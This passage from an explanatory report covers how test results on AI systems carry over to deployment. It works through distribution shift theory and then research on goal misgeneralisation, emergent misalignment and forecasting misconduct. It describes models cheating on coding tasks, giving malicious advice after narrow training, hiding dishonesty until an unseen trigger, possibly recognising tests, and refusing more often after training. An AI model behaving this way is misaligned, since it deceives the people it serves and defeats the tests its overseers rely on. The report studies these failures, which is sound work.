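Under label shift, the disease has become more common but produces the sign as often as before. If π is the share of patients who now have it, then 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.84, which gives π = 0.9. The program still catches 90% of patients with the disease and clears 70% of those without it, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.

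| Kind of case | Share in testing | Share in deployment if covariate shift | Share in deployment if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, sign (program right) | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| No disease, sign (program wrong) | 15% | 21% | 3% |
| Disease, no sign (program wrong) | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| No disease, no sign (program right) | 35% | 14% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 88% |

If a conditional shift can change the relationship between the sign and the illness in any way, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. It would be 0% if some harmless condition now caused every instance of the sign and every patient without the sign were ill.

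The developers would observe the same things in all of these situations, so they need to know something about the disease to choose between them. If the sign is a rash that the disease causes, and there is an epidemic, label shift is a reasonable assumption. If the sign is something that leads to the disease, such as recent contact with an infected person, and more people have had such contact, covariate shift is more reasonable. Norton thinks every induction depends on particular facts like these about its subject.

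Inputs seen in deployment can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the sign must appear in 30% to 90% of patients, so a frequency of 95% would rule label shift out, but no frequency could rule out covariate shift. A few confirmed diagnoses from deployment would help much more. Covariate shift implies that 65% of patients in deployment have the disease, and label shift implies 90%, so confirmed diagnoses for fifty randomly chosen patients would usually be enough to tell which of the two is right.

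To prove their result, Garg and colleagues construct a classifier. Suppose two versions of Q(y | x), A and B, both fit everything the developers know. Wherever A and B differ, the classifier gives an answer that is less likely under A than under B. Its error rate is then higher under A, and the developers can't tell which version is true.

(In an appendix, they also claim that covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for *every* classifier in an example much like the one above, with the same one always higher. This is a slip. If we reverse all of a classifier's answers, an error rate of e becomes 1 − e, so the higher rate becomes the lower one. But the proof needs only one classifier for which the rates differ, so the main result stands.)

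The result concerns arbitrary classifiers, so developers can also get round it by assuming something about their particular model. Many tools for estimating accuracy without labels assume that a model's confidence will keep tracking its errors much as it did in testing. Garg and colleagues propose one such tool and accept that it must fail under some shifts. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present a newer one that adjusts the model's confidence separately for each class of answer, and report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. They mainly consider shifts in how images are acquired, such as a change in scanner settings. A new scanner changes the picture but not the patient's disease, so success on these shifts is little evidence about shifts in which the right answers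 change.

### Reweighting the test cases

Developers who can defend covariate shift or label shift can correct their test score by *importance weighting*. They count each test case more or less heavily, so that the weighted test set has the same mix of cases as deployment. Under covariate shift, the error of a classifier f is

$$\text{error}_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{f(x)\neq y\}\right],$$

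where the last factor is 1 if f gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. For the screening program, the steps are:

1. Compare how often each input occurs. The sign has gone from 60% of cases to 84%, so cases with it get a weight of 84/60 = 1.4. Cases without it get 16/40 = 0.4.
2. Apply the weights to the labelled test cases. Of 1,000 test patients, the program was right about 450 with the sign and 350 without it.
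3. Add up the results: 450 × 1.4 + 350 × 0.4 = 770, or 77%.

Under label shift, the weights depend on the answers instead. Positive cases get a weight of 90/50 = 1.8 and negative ones 10/50 = 0.2, which gives 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. Developers can't observe how common each answer is in deployment, so they must infer it from the inputs, as in the equation for π above. This works only because the sign is more common in one group than in the other. If it were equally common in both, its frequency wouldn't depend on π.

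The method fails for inputs that never occur in testing (P(x) = 0), because there is no test case to count more heavily. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help either, because testing gave no answer for these inputs that could stay the same. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) shows formally that once deployment includes unseen inputs, every possible labelling of those inputs is compatible with the assumption. It also includes a result related to the no-free-lunch theorem. If what a model has learned from P is useful in some deployment of this kind, there are infinitely many others in which the model would do better to ignore its input and always give the same answer.

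If unseen inputs are rare in deployment, they add little error to a forecast of average accuracy, but all of a system's catastrophic acts could occur in response to them.

Inputs that are merely rare in testing cause a milder form of the problem. If one kind of input makes up one in 1,000 test cases but half of deployed ones, each such test case gets a weight of 500. A test set of 10,000 cases will contain about ten of them, and those ten will determine half of the estimate.

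Almost every long conversation with an assistant is new, so developers have to group conversations by some summary, such as topic or type of task, and compare how often each group occurs. Garg and colleagues allow this if the summary keeps everything relevant to the right answer. Forecasting a particular model's accuracy also requires the summary to keep whatever affects that model's mistakes. For the classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows, the summary must include the background as well as the animal.

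### A bound with a term that nobody can check

Importance weighting requires either the answers for each input or the inputs for each answer to stay exactly the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, drop this requirement and settle for an upper limit on the error. Let H be the family of predictors that the developers are considering. For every predictor h in H,

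$$\varepsilon_Q(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in H}\big[\varepsilon_P(g)+\varepsilon_Q(g)\big].$$

Here ε is an error rate. The distance d measures how different the test and deployment inputs are, using only the predictors in H. Two predictors in H may disagree more often in testing than in deployment, or less often, and d/2 is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the combined error of h\*, the single predictor that does best on testing and deployment taken together.

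The proof is short:

1. The error of h in deployment is at most the error of h\* there plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree there.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree in deployment at most d/2 more often than in testing.
3. In testing, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors.

We can see whether two predictors disagree without knowing which is right, so developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs. They train a classifier to tell test inputs from inputs in deployment, and the worse it does, the smaller the distance. But λ includes an error rate in deployment, which they can't calculate without labelled inputs from deployment. Redko, Morvant and colleagues call λ the nonestimable term in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020), and most of the bounds they cover contain a similar term. For example,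 Ben-David and colleagues expect a spam filter to work for a new user if users generally agree on what counts as spam, but a developer who has only the new user's unsorted mail can't check whether they do.

The screening program shows how much depends on λ. Only four rules based on the sign are possible: follow it, reverse it, always answer "positive" or always answer "negative". The test error is 0.20 and half the distance is 0.24, no matter how the answers have changed. But λ is 0.43 under covariate shift, 0.32 under label shift, and 0.66 if the sign has reversed its meaning. So only λ, which developers can't check, separates a harmless shift from a disastrous one. The bound is also very loose. Under covariate shift, it allows an error rate of 87%, when the true rate is 23%.

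The bound gets looser for large networks. A richer family of predictors is more likely to contain one that does well in both settings, which makes λ smaller, but it also contains more pairs that could disagree, which makes d larger. Developers must also allow for chance when they estimate d from samples. The allowance depends on the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Even with a VC dimension of 10, and 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the allowance at 95% confidence is 57 percentage points. The bound is therefore more useful for listing what developers must assume than for calculating forecasts.

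Some researchers try to reduce the distance by training networks to represent test inputs and deployed inputs alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple counterexample in which the representations match and test error is low, but the network still does badly in deployment because of a conditional shift.

### Can more data replace an assumption?

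Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study what a learner must assume to adapt to a new distribution. Redko and colleagues summarise the two main results as showing that covariate shift together with a small λ is not enough, and neither is covariate shift together with a small distance. In both cases, for any learning method and any number of labelled test cases and unlabelled deployed inputs, some situation fits the assumptions but gives the method at least an even chance of being wrong at least half the time.

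In one example with a small distance, the points along a line are numbered. Testing includes only the odd-numbered points, where the right answer is always "no", and deployment includes only the even-numbered ones, where it is always "yes". The available rules answer "yes" up to some point on the line and "no" after it. The distance is tiny because the points alternate so finely that these rules barely separate the two sets. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both settings. But the rule that does best in testing answers "no" everywhere, so it is always wrong in deployment.

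Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under much stronger assumptions, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Imagine that half of all possible inputs have the answer "yes" and half have "no". Test cases come from all of them, but deployed cases come from only one of the halves. A learner who knew the right answer to a single deployed case would know the answer to all of them. Without it, the learner has to wait until a deployed input happens to match a labelled test input. Redko and colleagues give the general theorem: if there are |X| possible inputs, the two samples together must contain at least

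$$\sqrt{\big(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,|X|}$$

cases, where ε is the error rate we are willing to accept and δ is the chance of exceeding it. If an input consists of 100 yes-or-no features, and we accept 10% for both, the learner needs about 870 trillion cases. Assuming that similar inputs have similar answers doesn't remove the difficulty, since the number required still grows exponentially with the number of features.

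Ben-David and Urner find, however, that in some settings most of the sample can consist of unlabelled inputs from deployment, which are usually easy to collect. Redko and colleagues describe a case where such inputs are necessary. Three points on a line have the answers "yes", "no" and "yes", and the learner must choose a rule that divides the line at one place. Such a rule can be right about the middle point and one end, but not about all three points. If deployment includes the middle point and only one of the ends, the learner has to see some deployed inputs to know which end the rule must get right, and no number of labelled test cases can replace them.

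These theorems imply that when test results carry over to a new distribution, they do so partly because of some fact about the situation that the data did not establish. Developers who don't know what that fact is can't tell whether it will still hold after the next change. Because the theorems describe the worst case, they don't imply that test results usually fail to carry over.

### A certified system before and after a shift

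In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how such shifts affect a system with a statistical guarantee. They studied *selective prediction*, in which a system answers only when a case gets a high enough reliability score, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. The system's *precision* is the share of its answers that are right, and its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers. With enough labelled cases, developers can certify that precision is at least, say, 90%.

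Certification can require many cases even without a shift. If the true error rate among answered cases is 5%, developers need 179 answered cases to have an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision. If they want separate certificates for fifty groups of cases, they need 450 per group. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% limit, they need 13,407 per group.

Priye and colleagues tested shifts on classifiers that sort users' requests by intent, with a precision target of 90%. They created a label shift by raising the share of requests that fit none of the system's categories. When that share reached 30%, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers had to estimate the proportions, the system answered 68.7% of requests with 86.7% precision, which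 misses the target. Reweighting therefore corrected for the label shift only when the researchers knew its exact size, and it did so by making the system abstain more often.

The experiment created a conditional shift by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the inputs unchanged. Reweighting by inputs can't correct this, because every input is as common as before, so every weight equals 1. At 5% severity, a fresh set of labels brought precision back to 91.3%, with coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, nothing could be certified.

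A monitor that obtained labels for 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Small shifts are hard to catch this way because labeling 5% of 2,000 requests covers just 100 answers, and a 2.5-point rise in the error rate adds only two or three mistakes to them. Meanwhile, users have already received the wrong answers outside that sample.

### Which assumptions could hold for an assistant?

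For a general-purpose assistant, the assumption of covariate shift is easy to defend when developers want to forecast accuracy in arithmetic or established chemistry, because the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. It is much harder to defend for questions about prices, news or the latest version of a program, because the answers change. Even where the answers are stable, developers need test cases that resemble what users will ask, and users keep bringing new kinds of task.

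Label shift might hold for an assistant that sorts customers' requests, since customers gain nothing by disguising what they want. It is a poor assumption for a filter that looks for malicious requests. The share of malicious users may change while their requests look the same for a time, but users whose requests are blocked will rewrite them.

Covariate shift holds automatically for a model's conduct if developers leave its weights and settings alone after release, and "input" covers everything the model reads, including instructions, stored memories and the results of its tools. The chance of each output for a given input is then the same in deployment as in testing. Covariate shift may not hold for whether an action was authorised, which can depend on facts outside the input. The assistant that is "honest until C" satisfies covariate shift, but tests don't reveal its dishonesty because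 C never occurs in them. Developers therefore also need tested and deployed inputs to overlap in every respect that affects the model's behaviour, and they can check this only for the respects they think of.

Even a narrow guarantee can cover very few of an assistant's decisions. In another experiment, Priye and colleagues certified a language model's choices about which software function to call. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, was right 83% of the time. With a precision target of 80%, they could certify 79% of its calls, but with a target of 90% they could certify only 17%. This result is for single calls and does not extend to long tasks in which each step changes the inputs to the next.

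Developers can avoid assumptions about the shift by labelling a random sample of deployed cases. With 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives the measured error rate a margin of about four percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever has changed since testing. Developers can only do this once people are using the system, perhaps in a limited trial, and later users may differ. The method works well for errors that a developer can tolerate dozens of times, but not for catastrophic ones.

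## Do skills and good conduct carry over to unfamiliar situations?

The impossibility theorems describe the worst shifts that anyone could construct, but real shifts may be milder. Researchers have therefore trained many models under one set of conditions and tested them under another. Most of these studies measure skills, such as recognising animals in photographs. A smaller, newer group examines conduct, such as whether a model deceives people or cheats on its tasks. Skills and conduct need separate evidence because a model can stay skilful in a new setting while its conduct changes completely.

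### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied more than 3,000 trained models, most of them image classifiers. They tested each model on held-out images from the dataset it was trained on and on images from a different source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

When models' accuracy on familiar images was plotted against their accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy on familiar images accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly gathered set. The figure was 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images and were tested on pictures from later years. Enlarging a network, training it for longer or giving it more data changed both accuracies together, so the network stayed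 on the same line.

The line is straightest if we convert each accuracy into a position on the bell curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})=m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}})+c .$$

If m = 1 and c = −0.5, for example, a model that is correct on 90% of familiar images would be correct on 78% of the new ones, and a model that is correct on 95% would drop to 87%. Both models would lose accuracy, but the second would still be more accurate than the first.

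Developers can use the line to rank models without labelled examples of the new data, but to make a forecast they need m and c, which they can find only with such examples. Once they have the examples, they can test their own model directly.

Models that score better on familiar data don't always score better on unfamiliar data. Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another, which stained and photographed its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes a case in which the usual relationship reverses. Networks learned to read coloured digits from training data in which colour usually gave away the answer and some labels were wrong. When the networks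 fitted those wrong labels exactly, the ones with better scores on familiar data did worse once colour stopped being a reliable clue. When the labels were correct or training stopped early, networks that did better on familiar data again did better on the unfamiliar data. A developer looking only at scores on familiar data couldn't tell which of these patterns to expect.

### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

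Average Thresholded Confidence, the tool that Garg and colleagues proposed, tries to supply the missing figure without any labels from deployment. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the tool uses a score for how strongly those probabilities favour a single answer. It works as follows:

1. Developers run the model on labelled familiar cases. Suppose it gets 800 out of 1,000 right.
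2. They set a threshold so that exactly 800 of the 1,000 scores are above it.
3. They run the model on unlabelled cases from deployment. If 650 out of 1,000 scores are above the same threshold, they estimate that the model is 65% accurate there.

The number of cases above the threshold has to equal the number the model got right, but the two sets of 800 needn't contain the same cases. The estimate is accurate if the totals still match after the shift.

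The tool's estimates of a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data are often close. On newly collected ImageNet-style photographs, they were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6 points when accuracy was estimated by averaging the model's stated confidence. On satellite images, the tool's error was 2.7 points. It did much worse when deployment included new kinds of thing within a familiar category, as if a model had learned "dog" from terriers and was then shown poodles. In one such test, the average error was 4.2 points for familiar subtypes and 11.4 for new ones, and in another it rose from 10.3 to 18.3. No estimator can work for every shift, so anyone relying on this one needs to know which real shifts make it fail.

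In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten estimators, including this one, on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. They tested only whether each estimator ranked the models in roughly the right order, and called it effective on a dataset if the rank correlation was above 0.7. This standard is lenient because an estimator could overstate every model's accuracy by 20 points and still have a perfect rank correlation.

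Nine of the ten were effective on standard images that researchers had blurred or otherwise damaged, the kind of shift that earlier studies had mostly used. None was effective on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The most striking failures came from strong *spurious correlations*, like the link between grass and cows that the cow classifier relied on. In one dataset of faces, most of the people with blond hair in the training pictures were women, and the test pictures showed blond men. Models tended to classify these men as not blond, with high confidence, so an estimator that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy will overestimate the models' accuracy. No estimator was effective on this dataset, and two had rank correlations below −0.8, which means they tended to rate worse models higher. Average Thresholded Confidence had a correlation of 0.95 on damaged images, 0.39 on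 the faces and 0.05 on a set of chest X-rays with a similar flaw.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) traces such failures to the existing methods' reliance on evidence that comes only from the model under test. If the shift has biased the model's answers, it has biased the evidence too. The paper proposes consulting a second, more broadly trained model. This should help as long as the second model doesn't rely on the same shortcut.

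### From one unfamiliar test to another

Most of these results are about image classifiers, but distribution shift also affects language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares models trained on older user prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. As more months passed between training and testing, users' prompts changed more and the models trained on older prompts lost more often. A similar pattern appeared across groups of users and across regions.

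Developers who expect such drift may test a model on one unfamiliar dataset and take a good result as a sign that it will cope with others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is reasonable. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is making music". They trained models on one dataset for this task and tested them on seven others.

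We would expect scores on any two of these datasets to rise together, simply because a model that is better at the task will tend to do better everywhere. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether anything was left after allowing for that, so they calculated *partial correlations*:

1. They saved copies of a model at many points during training and measured each copy on the familiar dataset and on the seven unfamiliar ones.
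2. For each unfamiliar dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts a copy's score there from its score on the familiar data.
3. They subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If copies with 80% on familiar data usually get 65% on dataset A, a copy that gets 70% has a residual of +5.
4. They calculated the correlation between the residuals for dataset A and those for dataset B.

A strong positive correlation would mean that a copy that does surprisingly well on A also tends to do surprisingly well on B. Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. The same two datasets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. A model's scores could also differ widely between datasets. One model with 30 billion parameters (weights) got 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would get 50%.

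The study covers a single task and models of up to about 30 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards, and each model learned the task from at most 128 examples. It also compares copies of a model within a training run, so it doesn't refute the expectation that a better model will do better on most datasets. But it does undermine the extra confidence that developers might take from a single unfamiliar test. Once they know a model's score on familiar data, learning that it passed one unfamiliar test may do little to help them predict how it will do on the next.

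Research on removing shortcuts has run into the same difficulty. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another, and they advise practitioners to rely on whichever benchmark most resembles their own problem. That advice is sensible for a hospital that knows what its scans look like, but harder for the developers of a chat assistant to follow.

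### A skilful agent with the wrong goal

In all of these cases the model became less accurate. In the CoinRun experiment, by contrast, the agents remained good at a video game but had learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who ran the experiment, distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new setting (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). It may lose its capability and blunder into obstacles, or it may keep its capability and use it to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. The researchers call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation* and consider it more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do far more harm than an incompetent one.

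A success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, even though it did not seek out the coin. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. A developer who wanted it to find lines would have trained it the same way as one who wanted it to find yellow things, and seen the same scores, so the training record doesn't show which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect that agents will tend to learn whichever goal is easiest to learn among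 those that fit the rewards. But to predict an agent's behaviour from this, a developer has to know whether colour or shape is easier for this kind of network to learn.

More varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of the level but went on to find them anywhere. Variety can have a similar effect on skills. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues collected questions about pictures with misleading cues. For example, an umbrella on a sunny day may lead a model to answer that it is raining. After training on a wide range of these cues, one model's accuracy on cues it had not seen rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though its overall performance fell by about 14%.

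In each case, though, the researchers already knew what to vary.

### Narrow training that changed conduct broadly

Agents in CoinRun followed a rule that fitted their training perfectly. The experiment in which language models learned to write insecure code was more surprising, because the models also gave malicious advice on subjects that did not appear in their new training examples. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Since Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, others have produced it by training models to give bad medical or legal advice, or to exploit loopholes in how a task is scored.

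The measured size of the effect depends on how researchers test for it. The original study's best-known result came from eight questions selected because they produced interesting answers, and about 20% of those answers were misaligned. On 48 questions chosen before the experiment, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, therefore repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Any further training can weaken a model's good conduct, so they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code to isolate the effect of the insecurity. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code finished the example sentence with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

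The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the original study. Of 12 open models, however, only two showed it in both training runs, which had different random starting conditions. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect in only one run.

The figure "two out of twelve" makes the boundary between misaligned models and the rest look sharper than it is. Schreiber and Goldstein scored answers from 0 to 10 and counted a model as misaligned if the gap between its insecure and secure copies was statistically significant. A gap of 1.02 points counted for one of the two large models, while a gap of 0.99 did not count for a model with 70 billion parameters, which had a gap of 2.06 in its other run. The results support the idea that larger models tend to be more susceptible, but a developer about to train a particular model could not use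 them to predict what would happen to it.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies during training and found that the misalignment came late, when models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. They conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. This is useful, but they found each stopping point by testing the saved copies for misalignment, and the right moment ranged from step 8 to step 36 out of about 40. Developers who stop early therefore still need to test the model they are training.

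Training examples also do not have to look harmful to cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Training on the most downvoted answers produced more misalignment, but training on the most upvoted ones produced some too.

### Training for good conduct

If bad habits can spread from a narrow set of examples, perhaps good ones can too. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with difficult conversations from twelve domains, including law, health and engineering, and rewarded traits such as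 truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. In one conversation, a user wants to brighten the lights on hundreds of warehouse robots by pushing new software to them minutes before a VIP visit. A good answer offers a less risky way to do this. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

They also trained versions that separate some of the possible explanations:

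| What replaced 5% of the data | What earned rewards | Tests | Result against the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations from all domains | Beneficial traits | 53 evaluations built independently of the training data | Better on 44, significantly so on 30; significantly worse on 3 |
| Health conversations only | Beneficial traits | 19 evaluations unrelated to health | Better on 17, significantly so on 14; significantly worse on 1 |
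| Conversations from all domains except health and science | Beneficial traits | Health and mental health evaluations | Gains similar to those of the full version |
| Conversations from all domains | General helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant improvement |

The health-only version is the best evidence that good conduct spread. Its new examples contained no programming, yet its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, a large improvement that still leaves a lot of cheating. The helpfulness version received the same conversations as the full version but did not show the same benefit, so the improvement came from what the researchers rewarded rather than from the subject matter.

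The gains were smaller on the evaluations closest to real use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users, and on those the average gain was 3.6 percentage points. The average over all 53 was 9.1 points, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. Real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may partly have learned to recognise tests. Either way, a developer who used the 9.1-point average to predict the gain for real users would probably have overestimated it.

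The training also had the side effect of making the model refuse more requests. The refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the questions that neither model had refused.

They then tried to undo the good conduct by training the model to give bad medical advice, much as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while an earlier model's fell by 0.36. But the earlier model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show whether the rewards for good conduct caused the smaller drop or whether any long course of reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

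The 53 evaluations may not have been entirely unfamiliar. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test for deception and a test for cheating in code may both draw on a tendency towards honesty, which the training rewarded directly. If so, good conduct carried over because the new situations called for a trait that the training had already rewarded. The result would then give more support to predictions about situations that call for honesty than to predictions about situations where the right conduct depends on something the training didn't reward.

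Another OpenAI experiment had a mostly negative result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an intervention during midtraining, the stage between general pre-training and reinforcement learning. The idea was that models form expectations about how AI systems behave from the text they are trained on. Researchers took a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents, many of them fictional, about AI systems that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on as many documents about AI systems that choose to behave badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might mask the effect.

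The researchers tested the copies in settings progressively less like the documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one that had read about good behaviour first. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. In chat, the copy that had read about good behaviour and the one that had read about bad behaviour mostly did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On one chat benchmark, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. On tasks that required the model to act, such as writing code or keeping logs, the three had similar average scores.

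A developer who had seen only the multiple-choice results would have wrongly predicted how the model would behave in chat and when taking actions. Good conduct spread in the OpenAI experiment that used rewards to train a model on its own responses to realistic requests. It faded in the midtraining experiment, which used texts describing what fictional systems did. A great deal of further training followed the midtraining and may have erased the effect. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference was responsible, so a developer using a third method can't infer from them how it will turn out.

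### Could anyone have predicted how far it would spread?

These experiments show that training can change a model's behavior well beyond the situations in the training examples, for better or worse. Researchers can show this afterward by comparing the trained model with a suitable control. To show that they could have predicted how far the change would go, they need to make forecasts before training and count how many come true.

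Beneficial rewards improved 44 of the 53 scores. As a rough guide, a developer who repeats that method on a similar model has reason to expect improvement on most such tests. But the results come from one company's models, and they don't show which tests will get worse. Training on the documents about well-behaved AI systems did not reliably improve results once the tests involved action.

A model with emergent misalignment may answer one question maliciously and the next one normally. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read each question before the harmful training, and used it to predict how harmless the model's answer would be afterwards. Their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. However, they fitted these predictions to the model's scores on other questions after the training, so the method can't provide a warning before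 a model becomes misaligned.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of training can be predicted in advance. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misconduct, such as flattery and deception, before and after. This produced more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on this data make it significantly more deceptive?" For the final test they held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so a forecaster had to predict how new data would affect a stronger model than any it had learned from.

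A forecaster's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a case in which the misconduct increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they estimated the probability from a sample of the training data. The models whose conduct was being forecast scored 0.45 when they predicted the effects on themselves, though they were also weaker forecasters in general.

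Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the problem. One AI model searches the dataset for corrupting patterns and writes a report. Another rates how strongly the data pushes towards each kind of misconduct, and the highest rating indicates how broadly the damage may spread. A simple statistical formula then combines the ratings with how often each kind of misconduct emerged in earlier training runs and how prone the model already is to it. This system scored 0.80. It also beat AI forecasters that had access to the results of training weaker models on the same data.

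So the spread of misconduct is partly predictable, at least for this kind of training. A score of 0.80 still means ranking one pair in five incorrectly. Misconduct increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with the system's 0.13. The study also used only small datasets and training that imitates examples, so the result may not extend to the reinforcement learning that now shapes much of a model's conduct.

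The forecasts were also about answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used their system to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the resulting models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to such questions. In longer simulated conversations with one of the models, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who wants to forecast how a model will treat its users therefore has to predict both how training will change its test answers and whether its conduct in conversation will change in the same way.

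## What does a good calibration record prove?

Chen and colleagues' system for forecasting misconduct scored 0.80 for putting cases in the right order. A forecaster can rank cases well even if all its probabilities are far too high. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs the forecaster to be calibrated, so that events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Experienced weather forecasters are usually calibrated, but political and economic pundits often aren't. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) illustrates this with figures from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

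### How to measure calibration

To check n forecasts, we sort them into groups of similar probability. Group b has n_b forecasts, which average c_b, and a share a_b of them come true. A *reliability diagram* plots a_b against c_b. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, while Tetlock's optimists have a point far below it, at 65% across and 15% up. *Expected calibration error* is the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

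$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|a_b-c_b| .$$

The measured calibration error depends on how we group the answers. Suppose a model assigns 85% confidence to half its answers and gets 95% of them right, and assigns 95% confidence to the other half and gets 85% of those right. If one group covers everything from 80% to 100%, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 90%, so the error is zero. If each confidence level has its own group, the error is ten percentage points. Chance alone also produces error in small groups. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 90% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 90% by about seven percentage points on average.

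*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, therefore relies mainly on other measures, including the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If each group contains only identical forecasts, the score splits into two parts:

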